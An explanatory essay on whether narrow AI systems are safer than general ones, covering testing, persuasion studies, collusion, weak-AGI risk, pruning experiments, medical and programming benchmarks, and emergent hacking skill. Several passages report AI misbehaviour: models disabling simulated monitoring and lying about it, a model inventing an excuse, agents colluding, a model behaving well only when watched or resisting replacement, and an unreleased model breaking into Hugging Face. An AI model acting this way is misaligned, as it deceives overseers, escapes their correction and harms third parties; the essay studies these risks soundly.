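Whether narrow systems lack the necessary competence also depends on the domain. A system that does nothing except AI research is narrow, but it might build a general system. Bengio and colleagues warn that a narrow AI could find a way to create more capable versions of itself. A system that only knows how to hack could copy itself to other computers and steal money to pay for more. A system that only predicts protein structures has no comparable way to spread or gain resources. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to choose the domain carefully and to avoid expertise in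 areas such as persuasion and hacking. They also think loss of control requires intelligence, goals and the means to act together, so narrowing a system's intelligence is only one way to prevent it.

### Why narrow systems are easier to test

System safety is a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including the people who operate it. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies one of its lessons, the "curse of flexibility", to AI. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt. Software has no such limits, so developers keep adding functions and patching the problems that result, until nobody understands what the program should or shouldn't do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because they have a vast range of uses and inner workings that even their developers can't explain. He would prefer simpler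 models for many safety-critical uses.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, explain in more detail how narrowness helps. To build a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person, a developer has to define the task, collect pairs of photographs with known answers and measure how often the program is wrong. This work also produces much of the information a safety inspector needs. Suppose the program makes 10 errors in 8,000 pairs from an ethnic majority and 40 errors in 2,000 pairs from a minority. The overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, but the rate is 0.125 per cent for the majority and 2 per cent for the minority, which is sixteen times as high. A police force can find this out before anyone uses the program. Because the program outputs only a match score, it is also clear what the program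 contributes and what the officer is responsible for.

These methods don't work for a general-purpose model that summarises witness statements, because there is no single correct summary. A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. An officer can check it properly only by reading the statements, which is the work the model was meant to save. Narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors to keep up with. Uses of a general-purpose model are harder to keep up with, because a new one requires only a prompt. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces should prefer narrow tools where they can build them, and should suspend operational use of general-purpose models until suitable methods of evaluation exist.

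They apply this to any product that contains a general-purpose model, however narrow its advertised task. That seems too strict for some uses. If a police force uses a language model only to sort reports into ten categories, the force can measure the model's error rate on labelled reports, as it would for any other classifier. But this test can't establish how the model will respond to a report that contains hidden instructions, or whether the supplier's next version will make the same mistakes.

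A narrow task doesn't always make behaviour easy to specify. Chess and driving are both single tasks, but chess has fixed rules, while a self-driving car meets an open-ended variety of situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. How hard a system is to verify therefore depends on its surroundings as well as the breadth of its task.

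Measuring errors also doesn't make them acceptable. Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, where facial recognition and programs that predict reoffending have caused serious concern. Because these programs were narrow, though, researchers could study each kind and find its faults.

### Great harm from one skill

The argument that narrower systems are safer is about systems that escape control, so it has little bearing on the risk that people will use a system to do harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends that analysts keep these two risks separate. A narrow system can pose very little risk of escaping control and still pose a high risk of misuse.

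A narrow system can still be dangerous, and drug design is the standard example. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that software for finding safe medicines could instead propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules, though it had no goals of its own and no general knowledge. But a design is far from a weapon, because someone would still need the materials, equipment and skill to make the substance.

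Persuasion is a more general skill, and there is now good evidence that AI has it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

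| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Effect on opinion compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

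The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted. When it was held to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

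Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting two-point shift could matter in a close vote, but only if a campaign got a large share of voters into long conversations with its AI, and the participants in this study were paid volunteers.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, so their study shows how powerful one skill can be but not that a narrow system could have it. Arguing about ten different policies with dozens of facts takes broad knowledge. A campaign on a single issue would need much less, so a narrow system might be enough. The experiment also suggests an easier safeguard than removing knowledge, since limiting the length and speed of messages took away the AI's advantage without changing the model. Such limits would restrain only operators willing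 to apply them, and they wouldn't stop thousands of slow copies from talking to different people at once.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a specialised system can have serious effects across a society if people deploy it widely, give it access to important systems and come to depend on it, but that this doesn't show it could cause an outcome from which humanity never recovers. This distinction applies to both examples.

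### Narrow systems in combination

Several narrow systems together might be able to cause a catastrophe even if none could do so alone. The simplest way this could happen is for someone who wants a harmful result to divide the job into innocent-looking parts and give each part to a different system. The Singapore statement cites research in which combinations of individually safe requests were unsafe. Narrowness may make such a plan harder to detect, because a system whose abilities cover only its own part of the job cannot identify the whole plan.

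Bengio and colleagues argue that it is rational for two AI agents to collude if each can achieve more by working together at people's expense, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate. An agent that was good at hacking but poor at persuasion could work with one that had the opposite strengths. Each might have passed a safety test alone, but the pair would have a combination of abilities that the tests had ruled out in either agent.

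However, agents need some breadth to collude. They would need goals, a way to communicate, and enough understanding of each other to see what they could gain. A program that knows only about protein structures couldn't collude. The danger is greater among agents that have narrow jobs but broad knowledge, which is how Drexler describes many of his AI services. Bengio and colleagues consider AI without goals safest, partly because it would have no reason to collude.

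Systems can also fail together without cooperating. If many products use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, and an agent that receives a wrong result from another may pass it on. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers were worried about both collusion and shared failures but had little empirical evidence of either.

### Weak systems as the first danger

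A weakly general system is limited in a different way, because it can attempt almost anything but often fails. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a blog post by yrimon, argues that such systems could still cause a catastrophe before anyone builds a stronger one. The post criticises discussions that concentrate on superintelligence. It quotes Yudkowsky, for example, as calling an AGI powerful if it can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of human science, but a system could fall well short of that standard and still do terrible harm.

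According to yrimon, a weak system might also have a reason to act early. As AGI improves, it will become able to do significant things against its developers' wishes without getting caught. If its training has taught it to behave well only while somebody is watching, it may then start to break rules when nobody is. Later it will become able to build a successor that shares its goals. Between these two points, if its developer prepares to replace it, it may make a desperate attempt to prevent this, even one that will probably fail, because it can't ensure that the next model will share its goals. A system that could ensure this would not have that reason to take the risk.

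This reasoning requires an AGI whose goals persist from one conversation to the next, so that its many copies work towards the same end. A model that just follows each user's instructions would have no shared goal to protect, and yrimon sees no reason to expect AGI to develop one quickly. A commenter on the post also doubts that an AI would resist further research just because it was unsure of keeping its goals, since it might improve itself without having solved that problem.

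Some experiments support yrimon's concern. The Singapore statement cites tests in which current models, in certain scenarios, used what ability they had to undermine human control to avoid being replaced, but it concludes that this ability is insufficient for a real loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* likewise finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but plausible enough to justify continued monitoring. An argument that a weak system could end humanity needs a credible route to a permanent outcome that accounts for safeguards, survivors and recovery. Yrimon's post doesn't give one, so it is more convincing about a major disaster than about extinction.

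### Weak systems as warning and practice

The unreliability of weak systems is also a reason for hope, because when they misbehave, they usually do it clumsily enough that people can find out and learn from it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a game-playing AI that failed to answer another player and then claimed to be on the phone with its girlfriend. In other tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Most leading developers now test new models for abilities of this kind. Even yrimon's desperate attempt would be useful as what the post calls a fire alarm, since a model urging all its users to lobby politicians against its successor would be hard to miss.

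The value of this practice depends on whether its lessons still apply to stronger systems. Yudkowsky argues, notably in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that many won't. Until it has the chance, a system that would seize power may behave just like one that never would. A developer who thinks the two kinds equally likely might run a thousand tests in which a rebellion could not succeed. If both kinds would pass every test, the probability that the system is dangerous is still 50 per cent afterwards. The difference shows only when a system is strong enough to succeed, and people may then be unable to undo the damage.

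The calculation assumes that a weak but dangerous system knows it would fail and therefore behaves well. Real models have been less consistent, which is why researchers have seen bad behaviour. But models are getting better at recognising tests. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment. As models improve, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

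The blog post proposes an experiment on a small version of this problem. An agent plays a game in which it loses points for taking forbidden actions within sight of a watchtower. Valuable treasure lies out of sight, and the agent can reach it only by taking a forbidden action. The researchers have to produce an agent that obeys the rules everywhere, but they may train it only on data from areas visible from the towers. A method that worked would be progress, though it might not work on a model that suspected hidden observers.

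Lessons about people and procedures probably carry over from weaker to stronger systems better than lessons about a model's aims. For example, a company that takes a week to notice that a model has escaped learns that its monitoring is too slow, and that lesson doesn't depend on how the model reasons.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in that Raghavan and Schneier recount, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack was serious and unauthorised, and it happened without full AGI. This supports yrimon's view that the danger starts early, but not the more specific prediction that a weak system will act to stop its successor.

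A break-in at one company is still far from a severe loss of control, in which people can't regain control or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. But limiting the system to one domain would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, since a system that could only hack might have attacked Hugging Face too.

### The double effect of reliability

Making a general system more robust has two opposite effects on safety. It will cause fewer accidents, but it will also be better at achieving whatever it is trying to do, including things that nobody wanted. A simple model shows when the benefit outweighs the danger:

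Expected harm per job = (1 − q) × (1 − s) × A + q × s × H

- q is the share of jobs in which the system pursues a misdirected aim.
- s is the chance that it completes what it attempts.
- A is the harm done when it fails at an ordinary job.
- H is the harm done when it succeeds in a misdirected one.

In this model, a failed attempt at a misdirected aim does no harm. Suppose a system does 10,000 jobs of 100 steps each and has a misdirected aim in 10 of them. If its success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it fails at about 950 ordinary jobs instead of 6,300, but completes about 9 misdirected jobs instead of 4. Greater reliability reduces the total harm as long as H, the harm from a completed misdirected job, is less than (1 − q)/q times A, the harm from an ordinary failure. Here q, the share of jobs with a misdirected aim, is 0.001, so the limit is 999 times A. H is probably below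 the limit for a system that drafts letters, but it may well be above it for one that manages a power grid or trains other AI models, where a single successful misdirected plan could do more harm than many thousands of ordinary failures.

The people using a system can also misdirect its aim. Dobbe points out that accurate facial recognition, in the wrong hands, can reliably help to marginalise a group. He also notes that safety doesn't always require reliable components. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots know how to respond to unexpected weather.

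In practice, q, A and H change as reliability improves. People give a dependable system larger jobs, which increases the harm it could do, and they check its work less often. A weak agent that tries to mislead its operators will often be caught because its excuses are unconvincing. A robust agent would have better excuses, and its operators might not even ask for an explanation because they would have seen so few mistakes.

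## Whether strong but narrow systems can be trained

A system that could do only one job would avoid much of the danger of a reliable general agent, but few people would choose it unless it did the job well. The obvious way to build one is to train it on that job alone. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines two possible obstacles. A network may be unable to learn some skills without learning others. If developers therefore train a general system first, its skills may be too mixed together to separate.

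### Learning a hard skill from easier ones

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks a task based on parity. The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

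Each example in the puzzle has 64 bits and four switches. Each switch stands for a fixed group of four of the 64 bits. When one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. Nobody tells the network which bits belong to which switch, so it has to work this out from examples that come with the correct answer. Suppose the four groups contain these bits:

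| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0110 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0111 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | All 16 of the bits above | 9 | 1 |

A network that can already do the four small tasks can do the large one by finding the parity of its four answers. Those answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the parity is again 1. A network that has never learned the small tasks has to find the right 16 of the 64 positions, and there are about 490 trillion possible sets of 16, compared with only about 635,000 possible sets of four. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions gets half its answers wrong, because the bit it has missed is as likely to be 1 as 0. Training therefore gives the network almost no sign that it is getting closer to the right set.

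Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with different random starting values, on an equal mixture of the five tasks, so only a fifth of the examples were of the 16-bit task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks learned that task, typically within the first 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

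This is probably because the networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with two layers between input and output did learn faster than networks with one, and only 19 of the 40 single-layer networks succeeded. Widening the single layer to give both kinds about the same number of adjustable connections didn't close the gap. But the single-layer networks also did much better on the mixture than on the 16-bit task alone, although they had no second layer to combine the small parities. Some of the benefit of broad training must therefore have another cause, which Michaud and colleagues don't explain.

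Breadth helps here only because the skills depend on each other. In an earlier version of the puzzle, only one switch is ever on, so no skill builds on another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out how learning proceeds in that case. In simplified notation, the strength of a skill after training time T is

R(T) = 1 / (1 + C × e^(−r × p × T))

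Here p is the share of training examples that use the skill, r is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and C is a number that is large when the skill starts out weak. R goes from near 0 to near 1, and it passes one half when T = ln C / (r × p). A network that divides its training equally among five skills has p = 0.2 for each. If it trained on only one skill, p would be 1 and it would learn that skill in a fifth of the time. Nam and colleagues fitted their model to a network learning a single skill, and the model then predicted fairly well when a network would learn each of five skills.

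So narrow training is faster for independent skills but can fail completely for skills that build on others, and a developer needs to know which kind the job requires. The extra tasks that helped in the parity experiment were the four prerequisites of the target task. A developer who knew the prerequisites of a job could train on those and skip everything else. For diagnosing illness, the prerequisites might include reading, arithmetic, some chemistry and a sense of what patients leave out, but nobody has the full list. Pretraining on an enormous collection of text is expensive, but it covers the prerequisites without the developer having to know what they are.

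Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear that real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that for many domains, developers can train narrow models using only data from the domain itself, and that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaFold, an even clearer case, learned mainly from the sequences and measured shapes of proteins and became better at predicting those shapes than any general system of its time.

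These successes are probably due partly to training data that already include easy cases. Driving data contain empty roads as well as crowded junctions, and many large proteins contain simple shapes, such as helices, that also occur in small ones. The networks that failed at the 16-bit task had only the hardest examples to learn from. If this explanation is right, narrow systems are realistic in domains where the data include easier cases and success can be clearly measured. They are less realistic for jobs such as legal advice, which require much knowledge from outside the law.

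### Where a network keeps its skills

A developer who can't train a narrow system directly might train a general one and remove what isn't needed. One way to do this is pruning, which means deleting neurons or other parts of a trained network. Pruning would narrow a system easily if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, each with three 3-bit parities and the 9-bit parity that combines them. They wanted to keep the first family's 9-bit parity and remove the second's. They disabled each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that changed it least. Then they trained the remaining network on that task for 1,000 steps. This is too little training to learn a 9-bit parity from scratch, so if the network recovered the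 skill, part of the mechanism behind it must have survived the pruning.

They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill to 98 per cent accuracy. In many of the networks, a little training then also brought back part of the unwanted skill, while in others it was gone. The outcome depended heavily on the network's random starting values, so a developer could not assume that a method that worked on one network would work on another.

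A different kind of training gave a better result. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on the wanted task while adding a penalty for every neuron in use:

Total loss = prediction error + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared connection strengths of a neuron), summed over all neurons

For example, a neuron with two connections of strength 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. Training now weakens any neuron that doesn't reduce the prediction error enough to offset its penalty, and neurons that serve only the unwanted task don't reduce the error at all. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes separate skills. But these were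 tiny networks with eight known tasks, so checking what remained was much easier than it would be in a language model.

### Making a small model from a large one

Distillation is the main alternative to pruning. A developer trains a new, small model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. The probabilities contain more information than the right answers alone, since they also show which wrong answers the large model gave a relatively high probability.

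Michaud and colleagues first compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch on handwritten digits, with the narrow task of recognising only the even ones. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and looked for the smallest network that could reach 97 per cent accuracy. For a given network size, pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods. It could also produce smaller networks that reached 97 per cent, which the other methods didn't reliably do with fewer than 25 neurons.

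They then tried to make a language model that specialised in Python. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python files. For comparison, they trained new models on the same kind of files, some from scratch and some by distillation from a larger Llama model. Pruning was again much more efficient. For a given model size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python text better than the newly trained ones. The neuron penalty that had worked well on parity was less useful here, since pruning and retraining alone reached the same performance with less effort.

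More surprisingly, it hardly mattered which parts they removed. In one test, they deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When they deleted the parts that seemed least important for Python, the retrained model matched the original's prediction error of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. With random deletion, the error at the same step was 1.301. Careful selection gave the model a better start, but retraining removed the advantage. If Python had its own set of neurons, and the method could find them, deleting neurons at random should have done lasting damage.

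This result supports the view that a language model's skills are spread across the network, but it is also partly due to how the parts to delete were chosen. Testing every part separately would have taken too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated each part's importance. When they compared these estimates with the effects of actual deletions, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels between layers, so their selection of channels was close to random. They also acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

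The larger gap for safety is that the experiment did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills. It shows that a developer can make a smaller model that is good at Python, but that model may not be narrow, since it might still be able to write about chemistry or relearn to do so after a little training. The developer would also still have the general model from which the smaller one was pruned. A company that sold only narrow models made this way would limit what its customers could do with them, but it would have to guard the general model as carefully as before.

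### Programming and mathematics

Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent AI in any domain is now usually a general system. Even specialised models are mostly general models with extra training. Their claim about general systems fits programming and mathematics well, but it doesn't hold in every domain, since no chatbot predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

In 2024, OpenAI made a specialised version of its general reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system, o1-ioi, with its later general model o3. The ratings in the table come from simulated contests on the website CodeForces.

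| System | What it is | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | A general reasoning model | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | o1 with more training on programming and a contest strategy that engineers designed | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | A general reasoning model with much more reinforcement learning and no such strategy | 2724 | 396 |

The strategy for o1-ioi was elaborate. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs. Choosing 50 at random would have scored only 156. For o3, OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, which scored above the gold-medal mark of about 360. During training, o3 had also picked up a checking method that nobody designed for it. Before submitting a fast program,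 it would write a slow but simple one for the same problem and compare their answers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 had more training than o1-ioi and, for the IOI problems, more recent data. Specialising raised o1's rating by more than 500 points, but the next general model performed even better, so a developer who had spent a year perfecting the specialised model would have fallen behind.

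Specialists have since moved ahead again in this contest. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA trained two general models from its Nemotron family further on 22,000 programming problems. Their paper, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a version of the larger model scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. They ran it before the problems became public and under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the organisers did not supervise the run. The next table gives their results for a single attempt at the IOI 2025 problems.

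| Model | Kind | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General, small | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | The same model after specialised training | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General, large | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | The same model after specialised training | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Specialised training more than doubled the small model's score but added only about five percentage points to the large one's. Both specialised models still scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model that wrote the worked solutions they learned from, although they scored higher than it on another set of programming problems. Reinforcement learning on contest problems without those worked solutions raised the small model's score only from 21.7 to 24.9 per cent, so most of the small model's improvement came from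 imitating a general model.

Much of the large specialist's strength also came from its harness, software that had it write many programs, submit a varied selection, and revise its work according to the scores. On the 2025 problems, specialised training raised its score by about 31 points out of 600, and the harness added nearly 200 more. A general model can benefit from a harness too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard with gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, by generating many programs and choosing among them. Measuring how much specialised training adds at the top level would require running the best general models in the same harness as NVIDIA's specialist.

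Mathematics, like programming, shifted from specialised systems towards general models between 2024 and 2025. Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six, enough for gold, working in ordinary language. Google had given its model some extra mathematical training, so the improvement did not come from generality alone. By 2026, however, a general model, GPT-6 Astra, held the record for mathematics on Epoch AI's index.

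In these two subjects, "specialist" hardly ever means a narrow system in the sense that matters for safety. NVIDIA's procedure made general models better at one thing, and no part of it was meant to remove what they had already learned about other subjects.

### Medicine

Medical AI has the largest number of direct comparisons between specialists and generalists, and their results conflict. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models with AI tools for doctors. In the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, the tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini got 97.4 per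 cent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. It also reports that the general models scored between 77 and 88 per cent on realistic medical conversations, while the two tools scored just over 60.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each evaluator compared answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. A system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither.

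| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence did best on the quality of its sources, at +38.8. Its advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because the questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. It still led among doctors without accounts, though by less, and on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, where its accuracy lead fell to 14.1 points.

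The earlier study also has critics. One reviewer of the first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that its design had "fundamental flaws", but allowed that general models' high scores on standard tests might point in the right direction. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a lack of independent evaluations and of evidence on whether either kind of AI improves patients' health.

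The two results are compatible if they measure different things. An exam question has one right answer, and a model with broad knowledge and strong reasoning will usually find it. A doctor in a consultation may care more about a usable answer with a good source that is easy to check, and a company can design a product for that. Feng and colleagues similarly attribute the specialist's lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and they don't think it shows that general models can't serve the same purpose.

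Other researchers have compared language models with and without extra medical training, which is a more direct test of whether narrow training works. Such training usually helps a model of a given size. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, finds that medical models beat the general models they were made from on most of its datasets. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on German medical text. After this training, one of them won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general model with 24 billion parameters as it had before, though the specialised models became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

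Specialised models rarely outperform the largest general models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), whose questions are meant to be absent from the models' training data, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well ahead of every medical model. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9 per cent, about the same as Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Specialised training therefore seems useful for saving money with a small model, but not for outperforming a frontier model.

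For medical images, it is doubtful that specialist models have an advantage even at equal effort. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) finds that specialist models were slightly better on average before any further training, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On a set of chest X-rays, the general models began at 50.4 per cent on a scale where guessing gives 50. After modest training on the task, they reached 84.5, close to the best medical model. On other image sets, they overtook it. The general models also performed well on kinds of image that neither group had trained on, which suggests that broad training helped in a way that medical training did not.

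Extra training can also make a specialised model worse at its own subject. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a Llama model with UltraMedical, a medical version of it. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. Examining the models' internal components showed that the training had put too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge. This was a single pair of small models, but it fits the pruning results. A model labelled as medical can still be the same general model, with more weight on some of its existing components.

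Hospitals may not have to choose between general and specialist models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined general language models with specialist models that each analyse one kind of medical data, and called in a doctor when the system was uncertain. On three real clinical tasks, the combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone. Although the specialist models in such a system can be narrow, the system as a whole is not, because it relies on a general model to reason across their results.

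### Skills nobody set out to train

General training can produce abilities that a developer never chose. Computer hacking is a recent example. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researchers described how well the model could find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work independently.

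The change was abrupt. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. In another test, they ran models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

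The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently found that the model was very strong at hacking, and a later version was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attack exercises. These results confirm the ability but not Anthropic's explanation of it. The word "explicitly" also allows for a good deal of relevant training. A model that learns to program by reinforcement learning spends much of its time finding and fixing errors, and the public text it reads includes plenty about computer security. To find out whether that material produced the ability, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without it and test whether that model could still write exploits.

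Even so, the account is plausible, because most of what an attacker does is also ordinary programming. Both jobs involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, running it to check, and trying again. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The parity experiment is partly comparable, since hacking looks like a composite skill whose components all have innocent uses. However, the successful parity networks still saw examples of the composite task, whereas Anthropic says it did not set out to teach exploitation.

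Restricting a system to a useful domain, by pruning or otherwise, removes the dangers that lie far from that domain but not those inside it. Suppose a developer built a system that could only write and repair software, and did so as well as the best general model. The system would have no knowledge of virology and might be poor at persuasion, but it would probably still be excellent at hacking. To address that danger, the developer would have to accept weaker programming ability, control who can use the system, or find a way to remove the harmful abilities by filtering the training data or by unlearning.

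### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes current models general. If a model has learned a huge number of separate circuits, which are groups of connected parts that each carry out a particular computation, developers should in principle be able to move the circuits for one job into a smaller model that does the job just as well. If a model's intelligence instead comes from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one might be very hard to build, because whatever made it strong at one job would also make it strong at others.

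The unevenness of current models suggests that they use separate circuits for different skills. If they used a single algorithm, it would not be obvious why GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but makes elementary mistakes elsewhere, and extra training on contest problems would not be expected to double a small model's score. The hacking results and the way o3 learned to check its own programs suggest something more unified. In the hacking case, improvements in general programming and reasoning apparently carried over to hacking, a skill that Anthropic was not aiming for.

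A model may well have both some general methods for reasoning and a great deal of separate knowledge about particular subjects. Developers could then build a system with the general methods and the knowledge of one subject, and it might be as good at that subject as a general model. It would know no virology, for example, but it could reason well enough to learn virology from a textbook. A test of narrowness would therefore have to measure both which abilities a system has and how quickly it can acquire the ones it lacks. Michaud and colleagues did this for their parity networks when they tried to retrain the unwanted skill. The same test on a pruned language model would be a much better measure of whether it had become narrow than its Python score.

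## Whether dangerous abilities can be removed from a general system

Developers usually want a general model that lacks a few dangerous abilities, rather than a model with only one skill. For example, they may want a model that can teach biology and write software but can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A developer could leave the relevant text out of the training data, confine the dangerous ability to a part of the network that engineers can delete, or try to erase it from a finished model. The developer could also keep the ability and restrict who may use it.

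Removing an ability is of little use if retraining quickly restores it. Michaud and colleagues tested for this in their small networks by trying to retrain the skill they had removed, and other researchers now do the same with language models. The test matters most for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone can download the model and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies.

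### Filtering the training data

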